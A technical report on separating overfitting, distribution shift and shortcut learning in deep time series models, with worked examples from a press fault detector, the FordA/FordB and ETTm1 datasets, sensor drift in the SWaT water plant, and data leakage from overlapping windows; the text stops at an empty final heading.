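# Telling distribution shift from shortcut learning in deep time series models

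## What a gap between training and test results can mean

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a household's hourly electricity use or the force on a tool during one stroke of a press. The input to a deep learning model for such data is usually a window, a stretch of consecutive readings. In classification, the model assigns each window to a category, such as "sound" or "faulty". In forecasting, it predicts the readings that follow the window. In anomaly detection, it flags windows that depart from normal behaviour.

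A model often performs worse on held-out test data than on its training data, and the difference is called the train-test gap. The model may have overfitted to accidents of its training sample. The machine or its sensors may have changed between the training and test recordings, which is a distribution shift. Or the model may have learned a shortcut, relying on something that went with the right answer during training but later stopped doing so. Each cause needs a different fix. Removing a misleading pattern, for example, will help little if the problem is a drifting sensor.

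### A fault detector on a press

For *Right on Time* (2024), Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues recorded sensor data from a high-speed press that makes metal parts. The task is to predict from the readings whether a run is defective. The press works at different speeds, including 80 and 225 strokes a minute. Speed doesn't affect the quality of the parts, but it changes the friction and applied forces, which change the shape of the sensor curve. If most defective runs in the training data happened at one speed and most normal runs at another, a model can score well by recognising the speed.

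Suppose an engineer records this press in spring and uses the detector in autumn. Each window X has a right answer Y. The spring recordings come from a distribution P, which describes how often each pair of X and Y occurs. The engineer divides them into training data and a same-period held-out set, which is not used to train the model and shares no readings with the training windows. The autumn recordings, which come from a distribution Q, are the test data.

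### Overfitting and the two parts of the gap

With three error rates in hand, the gap splits into two parts:

test error − training error = (held-out error − training error) + (test error − held-out error)

If the detector misjudges 1 per cent of training windows, 4 per cent of held-out windows and 24 per cent of autumn windows, its error rate rises by 3 points from training to held-out windows and by another 20 points from held-out to autumn windows, for a total gap of 23 points.

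Only the 3 points lost on the held-out set are overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training sample, such as noise that won't recur. Training and held-out windows both come from P. The only systematic difference is that the model fitted the training windows, so, chance aside, a loss on the held-out set must come from the fitting. The model fitted neither the held-out windows nor the autumn ones, and those two sets differ by the change from P to Q.

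In image recognition, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested existing models on new test sets for two well-known image collections, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one collection and by 11 to 14 on the other. The team expressed the drop as the sum of sampling error, a distribution gap, and an adaptivity gap caused by years of tuning models against the old test set. With 10,000 images, sampling error could change accuracy by only about one point. Heavy tuning would have made the models with the best old scores lose the most, but they lost the least, and the team concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

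Both findings apply to the press. The 20 points include the effect of anything that makes autumn windows harder to judge, whether or not the model has a particular weakness. The split also becomes less accurate if the engineer tunes the model against the held-out set, because the held-out error is then too low and some overfitting is counted in the second part.

Published work often uses "overfitting" more loosely. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) observes that researchers tend to say a model has overfit whenever it relies on correlations that fail at test time. Kraus and colleagues likewise treat high training accuracy with low test accuracy as overfitting to a misleading pattern. In their controlled experiments, that pattern is present in the training data but absent from the validation and test data, so accuracy on either set doesn't measure how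 well the model would do on fresh windows that contain the pattern. It might do very well on them, which would make the first part of the gap close to zero.

### Input shift and conditional shift

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. A joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), where P(X) is the frequency of each window and P(Y | X) is the probability of each answer given the window. A shift can change either factor.

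Under input shift, which most of the literature calls covariate shift, P(X) differs from Q(X) while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). The press runs fast more often in autumn, but a part with a given force curve is as likely to be faulty as it was in spring. Under conditional shift, also known as concept shift or concept drift, P(Y | X) differs from Q(Y | X). For example, if the plant tightens its tolerances, a curve that used to count as sound may now count as faulty. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural architectures withstand change over time, describes the effect as identical inputs corresponding to different labels at different times. In forecasting, the equivalent is similar past windows leading to different futures, as Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) show for an electricity customer in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*.

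The survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) uses "concept shift" only for cases in which P(X) stays the same. This report uses "conditional shift" for any change in P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) also changes, because the two can easily change together on a working machine. For example, if faults become more common but faulty windows look the same as before, both P(X) and P(Y | X) generally change.

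Sensor changes are hard to classify because they can change P(Y | X), where X is the recorded reading, even when the underlying process stays the same. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists sensor replacement and recalibration among the typical sources of covariate shift, on the ground that the underlying process has not changed, but the model receives only the recorded reading. Suppose a force above 100 indicates a fault, and a new sensor installed in summer reads 20 per cent too high. A reading of 110 indicated a fault in spring, but in autumn it corresponds to a true force of about 92 and a sound part.

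### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is a pattern in the input that is associated with the answer in training but is not part of the intended task. Production speed is a cue if the faulty spring runs were mostly slow. A shortcut is a model's reliance on a cue instead of the intended evidence. For the press, that evidence is the part of the force curve that reflects the condition of the workpiece.

The vocabulary comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Among the many rules that solve the training data, those that fail on new data from the same distribution use overfitting features. Shortcuts work on new data from the same distribution and fail only on data that differ systematically, where the intended rule still works. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of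 stars from pictures of moons. The training stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing when the positions change, because it learned location. A rule based on shape would still have worked, and so would one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Tests on pictures with the original layout cannot distinguish these three rules.

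In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) later distinguished more clearly between problems in the data and problems in the model. They define a spurious correlation as a link in the data between the answer and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on that link. They also separate links that exist in the world from links created by sampling. If operators slow the press whenever it starts to knock, slow running goes with faults in any fair sample. But if the engineer happened to record the faulty runs on slow days, the link comes only from how the data were recorded. Either kind of link can produce a shortcut, and which features count as irrelevant depends on the intended task.

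A model does not necessarily learn a shortcut just because its training data contains a cue that would allow one. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained a sound classifier on dog clips that all contained the sound of a clock. Its recall, averaged over the dog and non-dog classes, was 0.791 on test clips with the clock and 0.797 on clips without it, and they found no sign that the model had used the clock as a shortcut. Much of the evidence here has to come from sound and images because shortcuts in deep time series models remain under-explored, as Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*.

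### Why shift and shortcut are not rival explanations

Distribution shift is a difference between two datasets, so an engineer can establish it without training a detector. A shortcut is a model's reliance on a cue that happens to match the right answer in its training data. If a detector learns a shortcut from a press's spring data, the shortcut is already there before anything about the press changes. It makes performance drop from the held-out set to the test set only when some shift alters the link between the cue and the answer, so one gap can involve both.

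Suppose a cue agrees with the correct answer with probability p in spring and q in autumn. A detector that uses only the cue has these same accuracies, so its accuracy falls by p − q. If the link between cue and answer holds, q = p and accuracy does not fall, however much else has changed. Compared with a detector that ignores the cue and has accuracy a in both seasons, the detector using the shortcut is less accurate by a − q on the autumn data. This is a different quantity from p − q.

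*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation close to this case, with shape as the intended evidence and colour as the cue. Colour agreed with the label 98 per cent of the time in training and 2 per cent of the time in the test data. A model trained in the ordinary way went from nearly 99 per cent accuracy to 14, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85 on both. (Going by colour alone would have given 2 per cent, so the ordinary model still made some use of shape.)

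Suppose instead that the link had only weakened, with colour agreeing with the label 90 per cent of the time in the test data. A model that used only colour would lose 8 points between training and test, entirely because the cue changed, but it would still beat the shape-only model by 5 points. A drop caused by a change in a cue therefore does not prove that ignoring the cue would have helped.

A shortcut can also fail without conditional shift. If the force curve fully determines whether a part is faulty, P(Y | X) for the complete window is the same in both seasons. The inputs shift, because slow running occurs together with a sound curve more often in one season than in the other. This changes the probability of a fault given the speed alone, so a detector that relies on speed will fail.

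### Why a small gap does not clear a model

If the plant keeps its spring schedule of speeds through the autumn, q = p and the detector passes its autumn test without using the evidence about the part. Bolaños and colleagues state the general rule that test samples from the same collection cannot diagnose a shortcut, because the cue is still there and inflates the score. Delzer and Bender (2026) make the same point about image models in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*. The validation and test splits for these models often contain the spurious correlations of the training data, so performance stays high until the model is used in a new environment.

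A model can score well on a test by using a shortcut. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays that used chest tubes as a cue, though doctors insert these tubes after making the diagnosis. Testing the model on more images of treated patients would not reveal the problem, because those images would also show the tubes, whereas the patients who need the model don't have one.

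A test set from different conditions may still preserve the spurious correlation a model relies on. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out when a shift can reveal such reliance. They argue that, under such a shift, models with higher accuracy on the original distribution should not also tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted one. On most leading benchmarks they do, which suggests that those benchmarks contain shift but not the kind that would expose a shortcut. Averaging over a whole test set can also hide reliance on shortcuts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found subsets of standard test sets, some covering more than half of the examples, in which models with higher accuracy on the original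 distribution did worse.

### Two meanings of "confounder"

Kraus and colleagues use "confounder" for a pattern that correlates with the answer during training but is irrelevant to the task, and so misleads the model. In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the word for the causal sense, so this report uses "cue" for the misleading pattern.

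The causal sense is needed too, because shift can mislead the person evaluating the model. Between spring and autumn, the speed cue disappeared, but the sensors, the temperature and the wear on the tool also changed, and any of these could raise the error by itself. The change of period is a common cause of the missing cue and the lower accuracy, so an engineer who sees both cannot conclude from them alone that the detector relied on speed. On the public dataset FordB, for instance, even the model that Kraus and colleagues trained without a planted cue lost accuracy between training and test, which they attributed to distribution shift.

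### The question the tests must answer

A shortcut has hurt test performance if a model that ignored the cue would have done better on the same test set. The natural comparison is with a clean reference, the same model trained without the cue. Both models are tested on the same data, so the difficulty of those data affects both and cannot be mistaken for the effect of a shortcut. Bolaños and colleagues report the figures needed for this comparison, again as averaged recall.

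| Sound and cue | Trained with cue, tested with it | Trained with cue, tested without it | Trained without cue, tested with it | Trained without cue, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |

For liquid sounds, the gap clearly points to shortcut learning. The model trained with speech in the background scores 0.268 lower on clips without speech, where the clean reference model beats it by 0.250. The reference model scores the same with and without speech, so both sets of clips seem equally hard.

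The results for the bird clips are less clear. The cue-trained model falls by 0.176, a statistically significant drop that the researchers count as a learned shortcut. Yet the clean reference, which never trained with wind, falls by 0.083 between the same two test sets, which suggests that the windless clips are harder. On those clips the reference leads by only 0.049, less than the margin of error of about 0.07 on either score. The cue-trained model likely relies on wind to some extent, but nearly half of its drop would probably have occurred anyway. Comparisons with the reference also need caution because it leads by 0.059 on the dog clips, where the cue-trained model shows no shortcut. That lead may be due to chance, or to the two models having learned from different dog clips.

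A model trained on data from the test conditions is a poor substitute for the clean reference. In experiments on clinical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reversed a spurious correlation between the training and test environments. A model trained on the test environment scored exceptionally well there by relying completely on the reversed correlation.

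## How drifting conditions and changing sensors produce a gap

If the process or its sensors change after training, even the best possible model of the training conditions may make more errors. The plot of error against training time can then look just like overfitting, with training error falling while test error rises.

### Where the shift comes from

Much of the shift in time series comes from trends and seasons, because engineers often train on the earlier part of a recording and test on the later part. For their forecasting experiments, Kraus and colleagues used 56 per cent of each series for training, 14 per cent for validation and 30 per cent for testing. If one calendar year of outdoor temperatures in Europe were split this way in time order, the training set would end in late July and the test set would start in mid-September. The model would then be trained mostly on rising temperatures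 and tested on falling ones.

A regime is a recurring operating condition, such as weekdays or one machine speed. A change in how often each regime occurs can alone raise the error. Suppose a fault detector for the press misjudges 10 per cent of slow runs and 30 per cent of fast ones. If one spring run in ten is fast, the overall error is 12 per cent. If half the autumn runs are fast, it is 20 per cent, although neither the detector nor the relation between force curves and faults has changed. If the spring recordings contain no fast runs, the held-out set from the same period contains none either, so its error is 10 per cent and the engineer cannot tell from it that the detector does worse on fast runs.

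Backup equipment can leave an operating regime missing from the training data. *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) describes a pump that stays off until the main pump fails. Unless the training data include such a failure, a detector trained on normal behaviour will flag the backup pump as soon as it starts.

Moving a model to a new site often changes several conditions together. *Shifts* (2021), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, includes a task of predicting how vehicles will move. The training data come from Moscow in dry weather, while the shifted evaluation data come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and include precipitation. A model that does worse on the shifted data may be failing because of the unfamiliar roads, the precipitation, or both. A separate evaluation set, also from Moscow in dry weather, serves as a same-period held-out set.

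Sensors can also change the data. A sensor can acquire a constant offset, recalibration can change its scale, interference can add noise, and a replacement can do all of these at once. Abdelaty and colleagues also list firmware updates, ageing communication links and changes to the production process. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* lists seasons and operating conditions among the sources of input shift, and outside interventions and changes in the system's dynamics among the sources of conditional shift. It adds that strong correlation between successive readings makes real drift hard to tell from noise.

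### One threshold and several sensor changes

The error rate of a detector with a single sensor can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose sound and faulty parts are equally common, and that readings for sound parts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), while those for faulty parts follow N(2, 1). The best rule is to classify a part as faulty when its reading exceeds 1, halfway between the two means. A part is misclassified when its reading is more than one standard deviation from its own mean in the direction of the other, so the error rate is Φ(−1) = 15.9 per cent, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

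Suppose the sensor reads 1 too high during the test. Readings from sound parts then follow N(1, 1), so half of them exceed the threshold. Readings from faulty parts follow N(3, 1), and only 2.3 per cent of them fall below it. The average error rises to 26.1 per cent. Moving the threshold to 2 brings the error back to 15.9 per cent.

Suppose instead that interference doubles the standard deviation of both groups and leaves their means unchanged. The error at the old threshold is then Φ(−0.5) = 30.9 per cent. That threshold is still the best one, because it lies midway between the means of two equally common groups with the same spread.

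| Change during the test | Sound parts | Faulty parts | Error at the old threshold | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N(0, 1) | N(2, 1) | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Offset of +1 | N(1, 1) | N(3, 1) | 26.1% | 15.9% |
| Readings doubled | N(0, 2) | N(4, 2) | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Noise added | N(0, 2) | N(2, 2) | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Offset and noise | N(1, 2) | N(3, 2) | 32.9% | 30.9% |

A change of scale that doubles every reading also doubles each group's standard deviation. But it doubles the distance between the means too, so a new threshold of 2 repairs the damage completely. An engineer who knows only that each group's spread has doubled therefore can't tell whether the loss is repairable.

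Knowing that P(Y | X) has changed doesn't help much either, because the offset and the noise both change it. In training, a reading of 1 means a 50 per cent chance of a fault, but after the offset it means only a 12 per cent chance. In training, a reading of 3 means a 98 per cent chance, but after the noise it means a 73 per cent chance. The offset changes the reading above which a fault is more likely than not, while the noise doesn't change that threshold but makes every reading less informative.

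### A test curve that rises without overfitting

The offset also produces the familiar learning curve. Suppose training lowers the threshold step by step from 3 to 1, using so much spring data that sampling noise has no effect.

| Threshold during training | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 42.1% | 34.9% | 26.1% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Test error with an offset of +1 | 26.1% | 18.8% | 15.9% | 18.8% | 26.1% |

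The training error falls at every step, while the test error falls to its minimum at a threshold of 2 and then climbs back to where it started. The detector has not fitted chance patterns in the training data, though many engineers would diagnose overfitting from such a plot. The error curve for a held-out set from the training period would match the training curve.

Early stopping, a standard remedy for overfitting, would also work here. An engineer who stopped training when the test error was lowest would keep the threshold at 2 and avoid the whole loss. But this would work only because training happened to pass through a threshold that suits the shifted sensor, so a better test result from early stopping is not evidence that the model had overfitted.

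### Recoverable and irreducible loss

The offset and the noise call for different responses, so it is useful to split the loss they cause. Write R_Q(f) for the error of a model f on the test distribution, R*_Q for the lowest error that any rule could achieve there with the same inputs, and R*_P for the lowest achievable error on the training distribution. If f is the best rule for the training distribution, then

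R_Q(f) − R*_P = (R_Q(f) − R*_Q) + (R*_Q − R*_P)

The difference R_Q(f) − R*_Q is the recoverable loss, which a model better suited to the test conditions would avoid. The difference R*_Q − R*_P is the irreducible loss, which arises because the test set is harder. The offset alone causes a loss of about 10 points, all recoverable, and the noise alone causes a loss of 15, all irreducible. Together they cause a loss of about 17 points, of which only 2 are recoverable. The offset adds much less loss when the noise is present, so an engineer can't estimate the combined loss by adding the losses each change causes alone.

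The irreducible part can be negative, because some shifts make the task easier. Suppose the sensor stays the same but only one part in ten is faulty during the test. The old threshold still misjudges 15.9 per cent of each kind of part, so the overall error does not change and there is no gap. A threshold of 2.1 would have cut the error to 7 per cent, so the old threshold adds about 9 points of error that comparing training and test errors does not reveal.

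How much error is irreducible also depends on the inputs the model receives. If each part keeps its own true value and the added noise differs from one reading to the next, averaging four readings of a part would lower the error from 30.9 to 22.5 per cent. No threshold on a single reading could do that, but a model that receives a whole window of readings might.

R*_Q is unknown on a real machine, so the practical substitute is the error of a test-period model, which is the same model trained on a separate set of data collected under the test conditions. This error is achievable under those conditions, though a better model or more data might reduce it. The test-period model may also rely on cues that hold only in the test period, as the model in the clinical experiment did.

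### FordA and FordB

The public datasets FordA and FordB come close to a controlled experiment on noise. Both contain recordings of engine noise from a 2008 competition. Each series has 500 readings, and the task is to decide whether part of a car shows a certain symptom. Bagnall, Davis and colleagues contributed both datasets to the UCR archive, a standard collection for time series classification, and described the recordings in *Transformation Based Ensembles for Time Series Classification*. FordA's training and test data both come from typical operating conditions with little noise. FordB's training data also come from typical conditions, but its test data come from noisy ones, so Bagnall and colleagues warn researchers not to pool the two FordB sets and redivide them. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) gives the same account of the recordings.

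Kraus and colleagues trained two networks, FCN and OFA, on these datasets without any planted cue. FCN is a fully convolutional network, and OFA adapts a pretrained language model to time series.

| Balanced accuracy | FordA, training | FordA, test | FordB, training | FordB, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| OFA | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

FCN loses 1 point on FordA and 17 on FordB, although its training results on the two are almost identical. The FordB test set has 810 series, so chance would rarely move accuracy by more than about 3 points. The drop also appears in the results that *FeDaL* (2025) compiles for a wide range of models, where most of those with 91 to 95 per cent accuracy on FordA have 77 to 82 per cent on FordB.

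Those figures don't show how much of the FordB drop is overfitting, since none of them comes from a same-period held-out set. The baseline results in *UCR Time Series Classification Archive* (Dau, Keogh and colleagues, 2018) help to settle this. They include errors for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each series the label of the most similar training series. Matching each training series with itself would give a training error of zero, but the published training errors are far above zero because they come from leave-one-out testing, which compares each training series only with the others. They therefore act as held-out errors.

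| Nearest-neighbour error | FordA, leave-one-out | FordA, test | FordB, leave-one-out | FordB, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 32.4% | 33.5% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| Dynamic time warping | 30.9% | 30.9% | 29.3% | 39.3% |

Euclidean distance compares two series reading by reading and has no settings to tune. It loses 1 point on FordA and 7 on FordB. Dynamic time warping, which stretches the time axis to line the series up, loses nothing on FordA and 10 points on FordB. Dau and colleagues used the training data to tune how far it may stretch, which could make its leave-one-out error a little too low, but there is no sign of this on FordA. The FordB test data are therefore harder for these classifiers in a way that overfitting does not explain. FCN may still have overfitted slightly on FordB, but FordA has a training set of about the same size and FCN's gap there is only 1 point,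 which suggests the effect is small.

Part of the FordB loss is recoverable. Bagnall and colleagues report that the winner of the original competition had an error of 14 per cent, against 24 per cent for FCN. Unless the entrants had better training data, at least 10 of FCN's 24 points were avoidable. The winning classifier used autocorrelations, which measure how readings a fixed number of steps apart vary together. It may have won because noise that varies randomly between readings tends to average out of them. The runner-up used the strength of each frequency and had an error of 16 per cent. A support vector machine that Bagnall and colleagues trained on the raw readings had an error of 30 per cent and would have come tenth out of twenty.

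On FordB, a method that repairs a model with a planted cue should be compared with the 0.76 that the same network reaches without the cue, because on the noisy test data the network could not have matched the 0.93 from training.

### When the test period is easier

The forecasting experiments by Kraus and colleagues also include gaps in the opposite direction, with lower error in the test than in training. On a weather dataset without a planted cue, the mean squared error of the forecasting model N-BEATS fell from 0.08 in training to 0.03 in the test. For another model, TiDE, it fell from 0.25 to 0.03. Overfitting can't explain this, because it raises test error relative to training error. A likelier explanation is that the weather was steadier in the test period, since the same forecasting method makes smaller errors when the series varies less.

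On ETTm1, a dataset of electricity transformer readings, the size of the gap is a poor indicator of model quality.

| Mean squared error on ETTm1 | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| TiDE | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| N-BEATS | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| PatchTST | 0.46 | 0.47 |

All three models forecast the test period equally well, although the gap alone would suggest that TiDE has overfitted badly and PatchTST hardly at all. TiDE may have memorised its training windows, or it may have learned patterns that held throughout the training period but no longer held afterwards. Only its error on windows it hasn't seen from the training period would distinguish these two explanations.

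### Shifted sensors in a water plant

In a plant with dozens of sensors, some may shift while others stay the same. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its dataset covers 51 sensors and actuators (pumps and valves), with seven days of normal operation for training and four days that include 36 attacks for testing. A detector learns to predict or reconstruct normal readings and flags moments when its error is large. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, found that many of the plant's sensors had clearly different distributions in the training and test periods.

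They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Let F_P(x) be the share of a sensor's training readings that are at or below x, and F_Q(x) the same share for its test readings. The statistic is the largest vertical distance between the two curves:

K-S = max over x of |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)|

It runs from 0, when the curves coincide, to 1, when the two sets of readings don't overlap. Because it depends only on the largest distance, a small offset in a very steady sensor can push it close to 1. Kravchik and Shabtai therefore also used the area between the curves, which for a single sensor equals the Wasserstein distance:

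K-S* = ∫ |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)| dx

When the only change is an offset, the area equals the size of the offset, while K-S depends on the offset's size relative to the sensor's usual variation. For readings that follow N(0, 1), an offset of 1 gives an area of 1 and a K-S of 0.38. For a steadier sensor with a standard deviation of 0.01, an offset of only 0.05 gives an area of 0.05 but a K-S of 0.99.

Three SWaT sensors illustrate the difference. LIT101, which measures the water level in the first tank, had nearly the same distribution in both periods. AIT401, a water analyser, kept a similar distribution with a slight offset, so its K-S was high but its area was low. AIT201, another analyser, had a very different distribution. Abdelaty and colleagues report that it ranged from 251 to 272 microsiemens per centimetre in training and from 168 to 267 in the test.

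Kravchik and Shabtai treat the low area for AIT401 as correct. That is reasonable if the detector tolerates small absolute errors, but a detector fitted to a very steady sensor may still react to a small offset. Their cut-off is also hard to apply to other data. They scaled the readings to between 0 and 1 but described areas of 10 or less as very low. If all the readings lie in that range, the area can't exceed 1, so the published values must be on some other scale.

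The same researchers removed twelve unstable features from the 126 in WADI, a dataset from a small water distribution network. Abdelaty and colleagues report that one of its flow sensors reached 2.3 cubic metres an hour in training and 3.3 in the test. In BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 variables, Kravchik and Shabtai found that all but one variable had barely shifted. They took the contrast as a reason to check any finding on real equipment. Simulated sensors don't wear out unless someone programs them to, but the length of the recordings may also matter. BATADAL's training data cover a full year, while SWaT's cover only one week and so leave far more room for conditions the detector has never seen.

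### How a shifted sensor causes false alarms

One badly shifted sensor can be enough to set off a detector. Many detectors reconstruct all the channels in a window and average the squared errors into one anomaly score. Suppose each of SWaT's 51 channels is scaled so that its training range has length 1, and each normally has a squared error of 0.01, which makes the normal score 0.01. If AIT201 drops to 168 and the detector reconstructs 251, the sensor's lowest value in training, the error is 83. The sensor's training range is 21, so the scaled error is about 4. Squaring this error and averaging it with those of the other channels gives a score of about 0.32, roughly thirty times the normal level. The score stays there for as long as the sensor reads low, even if nobody is attacking the plant.

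More recent work finds the same problem in SWaT and indicates that much of the lost performance can be recovered. In *CANDI*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on normal data and set its alarm threshold so that 0.5 per cent of normal validation scores would exceed it. On the test data, the detector still scored a random attacked moment higher than a random normal one 82.7 per cent of the time. But its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacked moments detected, was only 0.291. A threshold exceeded by 5 per cent of validation scores gave the same F1, as one would expect if the shift had lifted most normal scores above both thresholds.

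Much of this loss resembles the offset in the single-sensor example. The detector's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises its performance over all thresholds, was 0.719. An area that large requires some threshold to give an F1 above 0.5, so moving the threshold alone would have recovered a good part of the loss. Kim and colleagues instead adapted the detector during the test, using unlabelled test data, and raised F1 to 0.752. The ranking probability rose less, to 0.889. They also studied server data, but chose five machines with prominent shifts, so those results don't indicate how common such shifts are.

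### Choosing sensors by looking at the test data

Kravchik and Shabtai left out the shifted sensors, arguing that they would cause many false alarms. When both datasets are available, they recommend using both to decide which sensors to drop. This makes the detector's test score too favourable, because the sensors that shifted in the test period have already been removed. On a real plant, an engineer has to choose the sensors before the next period begins and can't know which of them will drift.

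The SWaT test period also contains attacks, and an attack can change a sensor's distribution. In one attack, the attackers fixed the reading of LIT101 at 700 millimetres and kept a pump running for 20 minutes to empty the tank. The plant then took a long time to return to its normal cycle. Dropping sensors because their test readings look unusual may therefore remove the evidence needed to detect an attack.

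If a share ε of a sensor's test readings comes from attacks, they can raise its K-S by at most ε. A twenty-minute attack takes up 0.3 per cent of a four-day test period, so its effect on K-S is negligible. The longest SWaT attack lasted nine hours, or 9 per cent of the test period, and could raise K-S by up to 0.09, or more if the plant recovered slowly. The area between the curves has no such limit, because it also grows with how far an attack moves the readings.

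When only training data are available, Kravchik and Shabtai suggest comparing the first half with the second. This avoids using the test data, but on SWaT both halves come from the same week, so the comparison can't detect a change that begins later. They also advise checking the sensors regularly during operation and retraining the model if they change. To get an unbiased test score, an engineer could set aside an attack-free stretch from the start of the test period, use it to choose the sensors, and calculate the score only on the data that follow.

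Even when dropping a sensor is justified, the detector can no longer detect an attack that affects only that sensor. Abdelaty and colleagues argue that excluding devices and adjusting the alarm threshold are not enough in a plant that keeps changing, and that the model of normal behaviour must also be updated. For AIT201, this would mean updating the model so that a reading of 168 can count as normal, which is safe only if someone has first established that the water or the sensor changed and that no attacker was responsible.

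## Splitting the data so that overfitting can be ruled out

To find out why the press detector does worse in autumn, an engineer should first measure how much of the gap comes from overfitting. This requires a same-period held-out set from spring and a test set from autumn. If enough autumn runs are labelled, the engineer can also train a test-period model on some of them and keep the rest for testing.

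In the earlier example, the detector's error rate was 1 per cent on training windows, 4 per cent on held-out windows and 24 per cent on autumn windows. Suppose a test-period model has an error rate of 9 per cent on the same autumn windows.

| Comparison | Difference in error | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on held-out spring windows and on training windows | 4 − 1 = 3 points | Overfitting |
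| Detector on autumn windows and on held-out spring windows | 24 − 4 = 20 points | The change from spring to autumn |
| Detector and test-period model, both on autumn windows | 24 − 9 = 15 points | Recoverable loss |
| Test-period model on autumn windows, detector on held-out spring windows | 9 − 4 = 5 points | Irreducible loss |

The 15 and 5 points add up to the 20 points lost between the seasons, but the table's interpretation of them holds only if both models were trained on about the same amount of data. With 5,000 labelled windows from spring and 500 from autumn, the test-period model may do badly because it was trained on so few examples, which would make the recoverable loss look too small. The engineer can check this by retraining the detector on 500 spring windows and comparing it with the test-period model.

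The held-out windows should differ from the training windows only by chance. If they share no readings with the training windows, stretches from throughout the spring are better than the last two weeks, because the press may have drifted during the season.

### How overlapping windows leak

Engineers often cut a long recording into overlapping windows. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* that when windows of L readings start s readings apart, each window shares (L − s)/L of its readings with the next. For windows of 100 readings that start 10 apart, the share is 90 per cent. If the engineer randomly assigns 80 per cent of these windows to training, the chance that a held-out window has at least one immediate neighbour in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent.

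A detector could learn nothing about faults and simply give each window the label of the most similar training window. Neighbouring windows usually have the same label, so it might misjudge only 2 per cent of the held-out windows. It misjudges 24 per cent of the autumn windows, which have no neighbours in the training set, and the engineer would attribute the 22-point difference to shift. If the same detector had been tested on separate stretches of the spring recording, it might have misjudged 20 per cent. The engineer would then attribute only 4 points to the change of season and nearly all the rest to overfitting.

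Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, demonstrated the effect on 3,000 independent random numbers, which contain nothing to learn. The task was to predict the sum of the next 20 numbers from running averages of the past. Sums at neighbouring moments share 19 of their 20 terms, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar training example can appear skilful. When Li assigned examples to five groups at random and tested on each group in turn, the correlation between predictions and answers was 0.32, compared with 0.004 when the groups were unbroken blocks of time.

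On machine data the effect can be far larger. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, trained a network to recognise how worn a bearing was from recordings of its run to failure. Accuracy was 99.9 per cent when they cut the recording into overlapping windows and split those at random. It averaged 30 per cent when they first divided the recording into 44 chunks, assigned whole chunks to training or testing, and only then cut the windows. The labels depend only on when in the run a reading was taken, so under the random split the network could score well by recognising neighbouring windows. If the team had used only the random split and then measured 30 per cent on a second bearing, the drop would have looked like a shift between bearings, even though the network could not judge unseen stretches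 of the first one.

Leakage also depends on how many times the split cuts the recording. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) compares cutting windows before and after the split when forecasting daily temperatures. With the series divided into two or three consecutive parts, the choice changed the measured error by less than 5 per cent. In ten-fold cross-validation, which holds out each tenth of the data in turn, cutting the windows first made the error look up to 20.5 per cent lower. Many more windows straddle a boundary with ten folds than with a single split.

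### Which split to use

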